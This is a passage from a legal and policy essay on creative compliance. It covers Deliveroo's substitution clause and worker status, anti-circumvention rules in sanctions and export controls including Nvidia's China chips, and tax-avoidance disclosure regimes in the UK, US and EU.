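In November 2016 the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain asked for the right to bargain on behalf of Deliveroo riders in Camden and Kentish Town, London. It could bargain for them only if they were workers. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Decision on Whether to Accept the Application* (2017) records that Deliveroo sent riders a new contract on 11 May 2017, twelve days before the hearing. The earlier contract had involved much more control, including strict uniform requirements. Under the new one, riders could wear what they liked, refuse any order and work for competitors. They could also send almost anyone to make a delivery, without asking Deliveroo, even after accepting the order. Both sides agreed that the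 committee should judge the riders' status by the new contract.

The substitution clause puzzled the panel because a rider who did not want to work could log off, and so seemed to have no need for a substitute. The panel also questioned why Deliveroo would pay to train riders and check their criminal records if those riders could hand the job to a stranger.

Deliveroo surveyed its riders, and 14 of the 65 who answered a question about substitutes had used one or knew a rider who had. One witness, Asim Munir, regularly let a friend use his account and kept 15–20% of the fee, and Deliveroo did not object. Another rider was said to have accepted an order in a café, changed his mind and passed his phone to a colleague. The panel found this a little surprising, but reasoned that even if the handover was staged, it showed that riders could pass an order to someone else.

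The Central Arbitration Committee concluded that the right was genuine, which was "fatal" to the union's claim. It also held that Deliveroo's reason for drafting the contract this way was irrelevant, because the question was what the contract had achieved.

The High Court let the union challenge that decision only on the ground that it breached the riders' right to join a trade union under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that it did not. Article 11 gives trade union rights only to people in an employment relationship, and the court found the riders' virtually unlimited right to send a substitute "totally inconsistent" with one. The court also relied on the riders' freedom to refuse work and to work for competitors. It did not reconsider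 whether they were workers under domestic law.

The domestic question might therefore still be arguable. The panel treated Deliveroo's purpose as irrelevant in 2017, but in 2021 Leggatt held that a term is void if its object, judged objectively, is to exclude statutory protection. The legal scholar Gwyneth Pitt, writing for the UK Labour Law Blog (2024), calls it conceivable, but by no means definite, that a purposive approach would have changed the result. Striking out the substitution clause might not be enough, because Deliveroo really did let riders have other people make their deliveries. A tribunal would still have to explain how a rider had promised to do the work personally.

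### When a redesign becomes real

One way to tell a label from a real change is to ask what would happen if people used the rights their contracts gave them. If the valeters had stayed at home or sent strangers whenever they liked, the site manager could not have run his operation. Deliveroo's system could cope with both, since its app offered a refused order to another rider. Like Professor Willoughby with his bond, Deliveroo bore the real consequences of its choice, because it lost control over who delivered food in its name and risked harm to its reputation.

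By that standard, Deliveroo had changed more than the label, but it is less clear that the change affected the riders' need for protection. Deliveroo still set the fees and wrote the contract, and could end it for any reason on a week's notice. Many riders worked as much as they could and depended on Deliveroo for their main income. The vast majority saw no point in using a substitute. A firm can thus practise creative compliance without any pretence, by making a genuine change to the one feature that the law treats as decisive while leaving most people's working lives much as they were. A tribunal might ask whether Deliveroo's clause had a genuine business purpose, as the Supreme Court did with the share conditions in *UBS*, though Munir's profit from using a substitute would complicate the answer.

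Pitt wants legislation stating that a substitution clause does not by itself rule out personal service, and telling tribunals to consider how people use the clause, whether the firm imposed a standard contract, and whose business the work serves. There is a reasonable case for keeping some requirement of personal service, since someone who takes a cut from a friend's deliveries is behaving a little like an employer. If tribunals gave more weight to actual use, Munir and a colleague who always made his own deliveries could have different rights under the same contract, and Deliveroo would not know in advance which rights each had.

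*Purposive Reading of Uber BV v Aslam and IWGB v CAC (Deliveroo)* argues that both rulings treat the freedom to send a substitute or use several apps as conclusive evidence of autonomy, and so retreat from *Autoclenz*. This criticism fits *Deliveroo* better than *Uber*, where the drivers won even though they could work for competitors.

It is unclear how many firms will copy the clause. A lawyer quoted in The Irish Times' *UK supreme court rules Deliveroo riders are not employees* (2023) thought other gig companies might follow. Pitt acknowledges that very few businesses may want to let strangers do their work, but thinks the private delivery industry could adopt the model.

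### Australia's return to the written contract

The High Court of Australia gave the written contract much more weight in two rulings on the same day in February 2022. According to Clayton Utz's *The terms of the contract are decisive of the employee/contractor issue*, the terms determine a person's status unless the contract is a sham or the parties have since varied it. The hiring firm's label for the person is not decisive, because the court looks at the rights and duties the contract creates.

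The High Court of Australia's *Construction, Forestry, Maritime, Mining and Energy Union v Personnel Contracting Pty Ltd* (2022) concerned Daniel McCourt, a young British backpacker whom a labour-hire company sent to work on a building site. His contract called him a "self employed contractor". Self-Employed Australia's *Personnel Australian High Court The Written Contract* (2022) recounts the construction union's claim that the company paid its labourers 25% less than the industry's legal minimum. A lower court had reluctantly followed an earlier ruling and held that McCourt was a contractor. Barry Nilsson's *It's all in what's written* reports that the High Court reversed this decision by six to one. McCourt was an employee despite the label because the contract itself required him to cooperate with the company and its client in supplying his labour.

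In the other case, *ZG Operations v Jamsek*, two truck drivers had worked for the same business for about 40 years. They began as employees, but in the mid-1980s the company told them it would keep using them only if they bought their own trucks and became contractors. Each man formed a partnership with his wife, which bought a truck and invoiced the company. The High Court held that the men were contractors and that the company's greater bargaining power did not change the rights and duties in the contract.

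This approach makes a person's status easier to predict, but it rewards firms that draft carefully. The Derbyshire valeters would have found it harder to win in Australia, because they had signed contracts containing the substitution clause and would probably have needed to prove a sham or a later variation.

Parliament reversed the High Court's approach for the Fair Work Act, Australia's main employment statute, with effect from 26 August 2024. Courts must now determine the "real substance, practical reality and true nature" of the relationship, and consider how the parties perform the contract as well as its terms. Contractors who earn above a set threshold can opt out. The amendment does not govern other laws, such as tax law, where the High Court's approach still matters.

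The new test might not have helped the truck drivers. Their decades of service to one company would now count in their favour, but their partnerships really had bought the trucks and paid to run them. When legislators tell courts to look at working practice, a firm can also respond by changing how the work is done.

### The EU's presumption of employment

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, a person is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, and the platform must prove that the person is self-employed, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). Workers also gain rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

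Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. The day before it expired, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three states that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and found about half of the other 24 debating legislation. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The late states risk fines, and unions warn that some governments plan to use the change to weaken existing labour law.

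An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a member state that is late in writing the directive into national law, a rider therefore cannot yet use the new presumption of employment against a platform. Some countries already had their own presumption, including Spain, which has had one for food delivery since 2021.

The presumption should help most when the platform holds the evidence, for example about how its software allocates work. It would help less against a clause like Deliveroo's. The IWGB had to prove that the riders were workers, but it lost because the panel found that their right to send a substitute was real, and Deliveroo could probably have proved that itself. The directive also leaves the definition of employment largely to national law. Pitt, writing about the draft, doubted that it would necessarily defeat this method.

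In German food delivery, the redesign takes another form, subcontracting, which *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes as a structural problem. A rider who works for a subcontractor may have an employment contract, but not with the platform whose app organises the deliveries. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support such a ban on subcontracted labour. When they wrote in November, the Bundesrat was still asking the government for a draft bill.

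## Sanctions and export controls, where circumvention is itself forbidden

When a tax scheme or a false employment label fails in court, the firm usually pays what it would have owed anyway. Sanctions and export controls are stricter. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries, while export controls require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. Both usually also forbid circumvention, which means achieving a prohibited result by another route. Someone who uses a gap in the wording may therefore break the law.

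### The EU clause and the Iranian furnace

Article 12 of Regulation 833/2014, which contains most of the EU's trade sanctions against Russia, prohibits people from taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose "object or effect" is to circumvent the regulation's other prohibitions. The EU had used almost the same words in earlier sanctions against Iran, and its highest court, the Court of Justice, explained that wording in *Afrasiabi* (*Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 December 2011*).

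German prosecutors alleged that Mohsen Afrasiabi, who ran a company in Tehran, had bought a German furnace for making missile parts. The real customer was SHIG, an Iranian missile organisation on the EU's sanctions list. The manufacturer's director allegedly knew that the furnace was for the missile programme and hid this from the German export office. His company delivered the furnace in July 2007 and later sent engineers to install it. After a warning from the export office, the director did not make the furnace ready for use, so it never produced anything.

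The Court held that if Afrasiabi was acting for SHIG, the sale could break the basic ban on making resources available to SHIG, directly or indirectly. The circumvention clause covers different conduct, which avoids the elements of that breach "under cover of a formal appearance" but still has the aim or result of frustrating the ban. The Court drew on *Halifax*, a 2006 case about abusive VAT schemes, for this definition.

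They also explained that circumvention requires both knowledge and intent. A person who deliberately seeks to circumvent the ban has both, as does a person who is aware that taking part may have that object or effect "and accepts that possibility". Failing to notice the risk is not enough. The basic ban in the Iran regulation was stricter, since it excused only people who neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking it. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Legal impact of sanctions violations* notes that many countries can punish negligent breaches of sanctions, while circumvention requires intent.

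In June 2024 the EU added the Court's second alternative to Article 12, as Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025) sets out. Skadden's *EU's 14th Sanctions Package* (2024) describes this as an extension of liability, while HSF Kramer's *Sanctions tracker* (2024) calls it a codification of *Afrasiabi*. HSF Kramer has the better argument, because the Court had already read the same alternative into a nearly identical clause. The amendment still makes it harder for a national court to overlook that ruling.

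A workaround can be unlawful without succeeding. According to the European Commission (2024), a person can breach the parallel clause on asset freezes by participating in a structure created for circumvention, even if no assets reach the sanctioned person.

Afrasiabi faced criminal charges because German law already punished breaches of EU sanctions, but other member states treated them less severely. Directive 2024/1226 gave states until 20 May 2025 to criminalise intentional violations, including circumvention. Its list of circumvention offences is narrower than Article 12. It covers moving a listed person's frozen assets to conceal them, giving false information to hide who owns or benefits from assets, and failing to report certain assets to the authorities. For the more serious offences, the maximum sentence must be at least five years in prison, and the maximum fine for a company at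 least 5% of its worldwide turnover or €40 million. An adviser who uses a gap in the trade rules without hiding anything would not clearly fall within the directive's list, so his punishment would still depend on national law.

### "Evades or avoids" in American law

American presidents usually impose sanctions by executive order. Order 14024 of 2021, the basis for many of the sanctions on Russia, prohibits any transaction that "evades or avoids, has the purpose of evading or avoiding" its other prohibitions. A defendant therefore gains nothing by arguing that he avoided the order rather than evaded it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose a civil penalty without proving that he knew what he was doing, but a criminal conviction requires wilfulness.

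The clause has limits. In *United States v. Atilla* (2020), prosecutors argued that a Turkish banker had conspired to evade sanctions that the United States might have imposed on his bank for helping Iran. A federal appeals court held that nobody can unlawfully evade a sanction the government has not yet imposed. It upheld his conviction on the separate ground that he had conspired to send banned financial services to Iran through American banks.

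Export controls have their own anti-evasion clause in *Part 764* of the rules issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. It forbids any action taken "with intent to evade" them. Concealing material facts is a separate violation, so evasion doesn't require concealment. It is also a violation to deal in goods knowing that a violation has occurred or is intended, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is so. Wilful offenders risk 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

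Suppose an accountant sets up a trading company in Kazakhstan for a client whose main customer, a Russian arms maker, is now under sanctions. The client says the company will sell only to Kazakh firms, but intends it to supply the arms maker. The accountant thinks the company may well supply the arms maker and goes ahead anyway. Suppose also that each law in the table applies to him. The British entry follows the wording of *The Ukraine (European Union Financial Sanctions) (No.2) Regulations 2014* (2014), which Britain's current Russia regulations largely repeat.

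| Law | State of mind required | The accountant's position |
|---|---|---|
| EU circumvention clauses | Intent to circumvent, or awareness and acceptance that it may happen | He is liable, because he saw the possibility and accepted it. |
| UK circumvention offence | Intentional participation, knowing that the object or effect is circumvention | Suspicion alone is probably not enough to convict him. |
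| US sanctions orders | None for a civil penalty, wilfulness for a crime | He risks a civil penalty if the company supplies the arms maker. |
| US export evasion clause | Intent to evade | He may escape this clause, but not the separate one on knowledge if he thought a violation highly probable. |

### The 50% rule

Banks and traders need to know whether they can deal with a company that no government has listed by name. Under OFAC's rule, if sanctioned people together own 50% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, its property is blocked as if the company were on the list.

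Suppose a sanctioned businessman, Orlov, owns half of Delta Shipping. Americans cannot deal with Delta. If he owns 49% and no other sanctioned person holds a share, Americans can deal with it, even if he chooses its directors. If another sanctioned person also owns 1%, the stakes add up to 50% and Delta is blocked again.

Chains of companies can produce odd results. If Orlov owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of Delta, his economic interest in Delta is only 25%, but Delta is blocked because the holding company is itself blocked and its whole stake counts. If he instead owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of Delta, his interest is 49%, but Delta is not blocked. EU and UK asset freezes are harder to escape this way because they also cover companies that a sanctioned person controls.

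Suppose that Orlov sells 1% of Delta to a friend on Monday, and Delta signs a contract with an American bank on Friday. OFAC accepts in its guidance that a real sale can take a company outside the rule if it brings the blocked owner's stake below 50% and happens wholly outside US jurisdiction, but property already blocked in the United States stays blocked. OFAC also warns buyers and banks to check that the sale was not a sham. If Orlov lent his friend the money and can take the shares back whenever he likes, the bank should treat him as still owning 50%.

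A genuine sale made only to get below 50% is harder to classify. The seller's purpose is plainly to avoid the sanctions, which the text of Order 14024 seems to forbid, but under the guidance, the sale still takes effect. In the EU, Orlov would need permission to sell his frozen shares after his listing. If he had sold them shortly before it, the authorities could still ask whether he had kept control and whether the sale was part of the kind of structure the Commission describes.

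Legislators sometimes lower the percentage instead of relying on the general clause. *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (Council of the European Union, 2024) bars a haulier in the EU from transporting goods by road within the EU if a Russian person or company owns 25% or more of the haulier, subject to exceptions. The Council chose this limit to reduce the risk of circumvention, but a haulier with a 24% Russian owner may still transport goods.

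For most listed companies, American export controls currently have no equivalent of OFAC's rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, but traditionally it has not automatically covered their separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary to place the order, although exporters had to treat the connection as a warning sign. In September 2025 the Bureau issued an "affiliates rule" that extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed entities. It suspended the rule that November, after a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. Until then, even a wholly owned subsidiary is not covered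 by its parent's listing unless another control applies or it is buying on the parent's behalf.

### Nvidia's chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that could train advanced AI models. A chip needed a licence only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

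Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800 in China. It had the A100's full processing power but slower links between chips. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. The H800, a similarly modified version of the newer and much faster H100, followed in 2023.

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau removed the condition on link speed, because chips below the old limit could train large models almost as well. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The Bureau also controlled some weaker chips based on their density, meaning their score divided by their area in square millimetres, so that designers could not avoid the rule by packing the same technology into smaller chips. Chips scoring at least 2,400 were controlled if their density was 1.6 or more, and those scoring at least 1,600 if it was 3.2 or more.

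Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of both lines.

| Chip | Approximate score | Link speed (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
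| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Free | Free |

In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day". The government acted more slowly on Nvidia's H20, telling the company in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The government relented that summer.

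By 2026 Washington was willing to license a much stronger chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in January it began considering applications to export the H200, which has roughly the same processing score as the H100, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, without explaining why. Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

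Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as a way to stop this form of circumvention. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Under the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless an American company owns the buyer.

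The new rule also sets a numerical limit, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. An operator that serves Chinese customers with 500 H200s at each of two sites has a score of about 7.9 million at each. If the sites share work as a unified network, the rule adds their scores together and the operator is over the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate computing for these customers from computing for others. Separation might be a sensible way to track who is using what, but an operator could also disconnect two sites solely to stay under the limit. The evasion clause would then raise much the same question as the A800 did.

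### Compliance or circumvention?

Nvidia's defence begins with the government's choice of a precise rule. Officials could have restricted every fast chip in 2022, but they restricted only those that also had fast links. The A800 really did have slower links, so it was not a mislabelled A100, and Nvidia announced the change. Raimondo said in December 2023 that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful ones. An exporter who designs a weaker product to sell without a licence is responding to thresholds as one would expect. If that counted as intent to evade, exporters would learn very little from a threshold about what they could lawfully sell.

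The case against Nvidia relies on the purpose of the controls, which was to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses. Nvidia changed only one of the two features that made the chip subject to control. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and the model performed close to leading American ones on many tests. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slow links, so the restriction hindered them, but it did not prevent the result the government feared. Nvidia's openness does not rule out evasion, because the export rules treat evasion and concealment as separate violations.

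Nvidia has the stronger legal position. The 2022 rule did not cover the chips, officials responded by rewriting it, and there appears to have been no public prosecution for using these chips to evade it. A court applying *Afrasiabi* might examine the "formal appearance" more closely, but it would still have to explain how selling a permitted chip frustrated a ban that did not cover it. The A800 still looks like creative compliance, because it met the test while preserving most of what the government wanted to withhold. That description would be unfair only if officials had intended to let China have chips that powerful with slower links, and their decision a year later suggests that they had not.

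### Why forbid avoidance here and tolerate it in tax?

A government can usually remedy tax avoidance later by collecting the money with interest, but it cannot recall a missile part or undo the training of an AI model. In *Afrasiabi* the Court stressed that the measures against Iran were preventive. Judges therefore had to assess the danger as it stood when the defendants acted, and supplying a furnace that was not yet working could still break the rules.

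Tax law applies to almost everyone and deliberately lets people pay less tax in some ways, such as by saving into a pension. Sanctions are meant to cut off a particular person or activity, and legislators seldom want to leave that person an easier route. Foreign governments, which have more resources than an ordinary taxpayer, may also organise ways around sanctions.

These reasons are weaker for chips, where the government wants to allow some sales and has to say which. Fixed thresholds are also easier to correct in export control than in tax. A court struck down the regulation the US Treasury used against Liberty Global because the Treasury had skipped public consultation, but Congress has exempted the Bureau's export rules from that requirement. Because the Bureau can change a threshold at once, it has less need to punish people for designing chips to meet the old one, although it cannot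 reach chips already delivered.

### The cost of caution

Broad clauses and severe penalties encourage firms to refuse lawful business. A bank might earn a few thousand pounds from Delta Shipping but risk a fine of millions if it has misjudged Orlov's 49% stake. It may therefore reject any company in which a sanctioned person holds a 25% stake, and the other shareholders and the staff then bear much of the harm from sanctions that do not apply to them.

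Aid organisations have met the same caution. In *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), Sue Eckert, Kay Guinane and Andrea Hall surveyed American charities working abroad and found that about two-thirds had trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers or higher fees. Sanctions were only part of the cause. Banks also worry about money laundering and terrorist financing, and the survey does not separate these effects. The UN Security Council adopted a general humanitarian exemption from its asset freezes in 2022, but it helps only if banks are willing to rely on it.

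The EU has tried to forbid one kind of over-compliance through its Blocking Regulation, which prohibits European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, including some on Iran. ADVANT Beiten's *On the Interpretation of the EU Blocking Regulation by the ECJ* (2022) discusses the case of Bank Melli Iran, whose German telephone company had ended its contracts without giving a reason. The Court of Justice held that a company need not normally give one. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the American sanctions, it must prove another motive. National courts must also weigh the losses it would suffer by keeping the customer. These were potentially large here because the telephone company's parent earned about half its turnover in the United States.

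Over-compliance is hard to measure because firms rarely explain why they refuse business. Nvidia now has a board committee on national security and export controls, and a Chinese analyst quoted in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) says it may lead to "self-imposed restrictions". The company's decision to stop shipping licensed chips could be an early example, or it could equally be a response to Beijing's import limits.

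## Duties to disclose avoidance schemes

British tax law has mostly been more lenient with avoidance schemes than sanctions law, which forbids workarounds. It lets people sell the schemes, but since 2004 it has required the seller, or sometimes the user, to report them to the tax authority, HMRC. HMRC can then find the users and challenge their tax returns, or ask for a change in the law before many more people buy. Without these reports, it might learn of a scheme only by noticing something odd in a return a year or more later.

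The rules are called DOTAS, for Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes. The duty to report doesn't depend on whether the scheme works, and HMRC does not approve a scheme by registering it.

### One scheme under the UK rules

The surveyor in the earlier example would normally owe about £27,000 in income tax on £100,000 of fees. She used a scheme of loans and sales to set a paper loss against those fees. Suppose the promoter sells the same scheme to 200 people for £8,000 each.

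The promoter must first check whether a tax advantage is one of the main benefits he expects from the scheme, and whether the scheme has a "hallmark", a feature that the rules treat as a sign of avoidance. This scheme probably has more than one of the hallmarks, which include a wish to keep the scheme secret from HMRC or competitors, a fee that reflects the tax saving, standardised documents, and losses that several individuals will set against their income.

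The promoter has five days from making the scheme available to tell HMRC how it works, according to HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes overview*. The user must report the scheme instead if a foreign promoter has not done so, if a firm designed it for itself, or if the promoter is a lawyer bound by client confidentiality not to disclose it. HMRC gives the scheme a reference number, which the promoter passes on and the surveyor enters on her tax return, according to HMRC's *Finding avoidance*. HMRC can now open enquiries into all 200 returns.

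Until 2014 the surveyor could usually keep the £27,000 during the dispute, which often lasted years. Parliament then introduced accelerated payment notices, which let HMRC demand the disputed tax from users of a disclosed scheme before the dispute was settled. She would normally have 90 days to pay and could not appeal the notice to a tribunal, though HMRC would repay her with interest if she won the dispute. Being able to delay payment had made even a scheme that would probably fail worth buying, and the notices removed much of that benefit.

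Later measures targeted the sellers. Since November 2017, anyone who earns a fee for designing, selling or otherwise enabling an abusive scheme has risked a penalty equal to that fee once the scheme is defeated. The promoter could lose the whole £1.6 million he charged. "Abusive" has the same meaning as in the general anti-abuse rule. Since 2021 HMRC has also been able to issue a stop notice, which orders a promoter to stop selling a particular scheme. Breaching a notice became a crime in 2024.

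### What the Finance Act 2026 added

Promoters got round stop notices by closing the company that had received one and selling a similar scheme through another. HMRC's consultation paper *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) gives an illustration in which a second company, with different directors, takes over 900 of the first company's 1,000 customers and sells for four months before HMRC has enough evidence for a new notice. The delay earns the promoter £4 million in fees, at £1 million a month, and costs the state £8 million in lost tax, at £2 million a month.

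In the same paper, the government proposed to make it a crime to fail to report a scheme, punishable by up to two years in prison, regardless of the promoter's intent or whether the scheme worked. It later dropped the idea. Hansard's *Finance (No. 2) Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2026) records the debate on its replacement, a ban on promoting arrangements that have "no realistic prospect" of success. HMRC can also ban other schemes through regulations that Parliament must approve. A promoter who breaks the ban risks prosecution or a civil penalty of up to £1 million plus £5,000 for each participant, according to RegFollower, a tax news service.

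Part 6 of the *Finance Act 2026* (2026) also created promoter action notices. If a promoter has broken the ban or a stop notice, HMRC can order businesses such as banks and social media companies to stop supplying services the promoter uses to sell schemes. The minister told MPs that this was a way to reach promoters who operate from abroad but need British customers. Since 18 March, HMRC has also been able to impose DOTAS penalties without first asking a tribunal, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports.

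Britain's ban goes well beyond disclosure, because a promoter who sells a hopeless scheme now commits an offence even if they report it promptly and accurately. The Chartered Institute of Taxation objected in Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill 2025-26* that the offence required no dishonesty and allowed no defence of reasonable professional judgement, so it might deter advisers from giving legitimate advice on unsettled law. Ministers replied that they did not mean to stop advisers from recommending positions that HMRC merely disagrees with. The words "no realistic prospect" leave room for ordinary disagreement, but they also give promoters a new reason to shop around for a favourable opinion.

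HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025), the policy paper published with the Budget, estimates that the measures will have a "negligible" effect on revenue in every year to 2030–31.

### Listed transactions in the United States

American taxpayers must report several kinds of transaction, including some with confidentiality terms, refundable fees or large losses. These categories resemble the British hallmarks. The best known kind is the listed transaction, which the IRS has identified as tax avoidance. The duty also covers anything substantially similar, so changing a few details does not remove it. AI researchers have since used the resulting list of known shelters as material for a dataset.

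In July, the IRS (2026) added to the list certain trusts that people had presented as charitable and used to claim that they owed no tax on the sale of property. Advisers and certain participants must now report these arrangements. People who filed their returns before the IRS listed a transaction must also disclose it within 90 days if the IRS can still assess tax for the year the return covers (EY, 2026).

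An individual who fails to report a listed transaction can owe a penalty of 75% of the tax saved, up to $100,000, even if the tax treatment turns out to be right.

Hallmarks can cover schemes that officials have never seen, whereas the IRS must find a scheme before listing it. Listing has also become slower. The IRS used to list schemes by publishing a notice, but in *Mann Construction* (2022) a federal appeals court held one such notice invalid because the IRS had skipped public consultation. The Treasury later lost its regulation against Liberty Global for the same reason. The IRS now lists transactions by regulation, and it took more than two years to finish the rule on charitable trusts that it proposed in March 2024.

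### The notice on "tax-aware" funds

In September 2026 the Treasury signalled in a notice that it might act against a much larger market. *IRS threatens crackdown on array of Wall Street tax dodges* (Accounting Today, 2026) called the notice a big step towards curbing a boom in investment strategies that cut tax bills. One of these strategies helps wealthy people reduce the tax on their ordinary income, and *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, 2026) credits the fund manager AQR with popularising it.

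AQR's Delphi Plus strategy uses derivatives to produce ordinary losses, which investors can deduct from income such as salaries, according to *AQR's $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026). Capital losses are much less useful because an individual can deduct only $3,000 of them from a salary each year.

One technique described in the notice depends on a choice in the tax rules for currency contracts. Gains and losses on these contracts are normally ordinary, but for some of them an investor can elect capital treatment by the end of the day. Suppose she makes two opposite bets on the euro in the morning. By evening one has gained $100,000 and the other has lost $100,000, so apart from tax she is no better or worse off. If she elects capital treatment only for the winner, she can deduct the $100,000 loss from her salary, saving $37,000 in tax at the top rate,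 and offset the gain with capital losses from elsewhere.

The notice created no new duty to report because it did not list any transaction or change any rule, but it warned that later guidance could apply retroactively. AQR says it designs its strategies primarily to earn investment returns. Delphi Plus more than doubled its assets in the first nine months of 2026, but nearly all of that period came before the notice, so the growth does not show how investors reacted to it.

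Some of them may have had to report their losses anyway. American rules generally require individuals to disclose a loss of $50,000 or more on a foreign currency transaction, so the investor in the example might already have told the IRS about hers.

### DAC6 and lawyers' confidentiality

The EU's disclosure law, a 2018 directive known as DAC6, applies to cross-border arrangements. People who design, sell or help to carry out an arrangement with one of the hallmarks listed in the directive have 30 days to report it, and the member states share the reports. Some hallmarks count only if a tax advantage was a main expected benefit. One of these covers buying a loss-making company, ending its main business and using its losses, much as Matco did in *Deans Knight*. Other hallmarks apply whatever the purpose, including one for structures that undermine the automatic exchange of information about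 bank accounts.

Member states may excuse advisers from reporting when legal privilege forbids it. The directive originally required such an adviser to notify any other intermediary involved, who would then report the arrangement. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (2022), the Court of Justice held that lawyers could not be required to do this. The notification would reveal to outsiders that the client had consulted the lawyer, a fact that is itself confidential, and it was unnecessary because the other intermediaries had their own duty to report. Lawyers may still have to notify their own client, who may then have to report the arrangement.

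Belgian tax lawyers then challenged more of the directive. In July 2024 the Court upheld it in *Belgian Association of Tax Lawyers*. The Court accepted that the duty could cover lawful planning but found the intrusion proportionate to the aim of discouraging aggressive schemes. It also confined the 2022 ruling to lawyers in the strict sense. Tax advisers who are not lawyers must therefore still notify the other intermediaries, even if national law binds them to secrecy and lets them represent clients in court.

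This lets lawyers keep their clients' information confidential, while the authorities usually still get a report from someone else. Britain achieves a similar result by making the client responsible for reporting instead.

### Has disclosure reduced avoidance?

HMRC received 587 disclosures in 2004–05 but only 77 in the year to September 2013, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013). Later HMRC figures given to Parliament show a fall of over 95% since 2005–06. Part of the fall reflects a real decline in avoidance, since HMRC says large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly moved away from it. But the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance tackling marketed avoidance schemes*, written when promoters were still disclosing over 100 new schemes a year, found little evidence that HMRC was stopping the sale of highly contrived schemes to large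 numbers of people.

Disguised pay schemes show why a fall in disclosures can be misleading. They typically pay workers partly in supposed loans, and Parliament later imposed a special tax, the loan charge, on many of those loans. HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* counts 113 disclosures of schemes covered by that charge between 2004 and 2014, and none in the next five years. HMRC believes that promoters stopped disclosing schemes because doing so could now trigger accelerated payment notices. That can't be the whole explanation, since disclosures had already fallen from 26 in 2011–12 to 7 and then 5 in the two years before the notices began.

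About 36,000 people still used an avoidance scheme in 2022–23, and disguised pay dominated the market. HMRC says promoters now redesign schemes to miss the hallmarks that trigger disclosure, or rely on tenuous arguments that the hallmarks do not apply. Promoters can thus use creative compliance to get around a disclosure duty written in precise terms.

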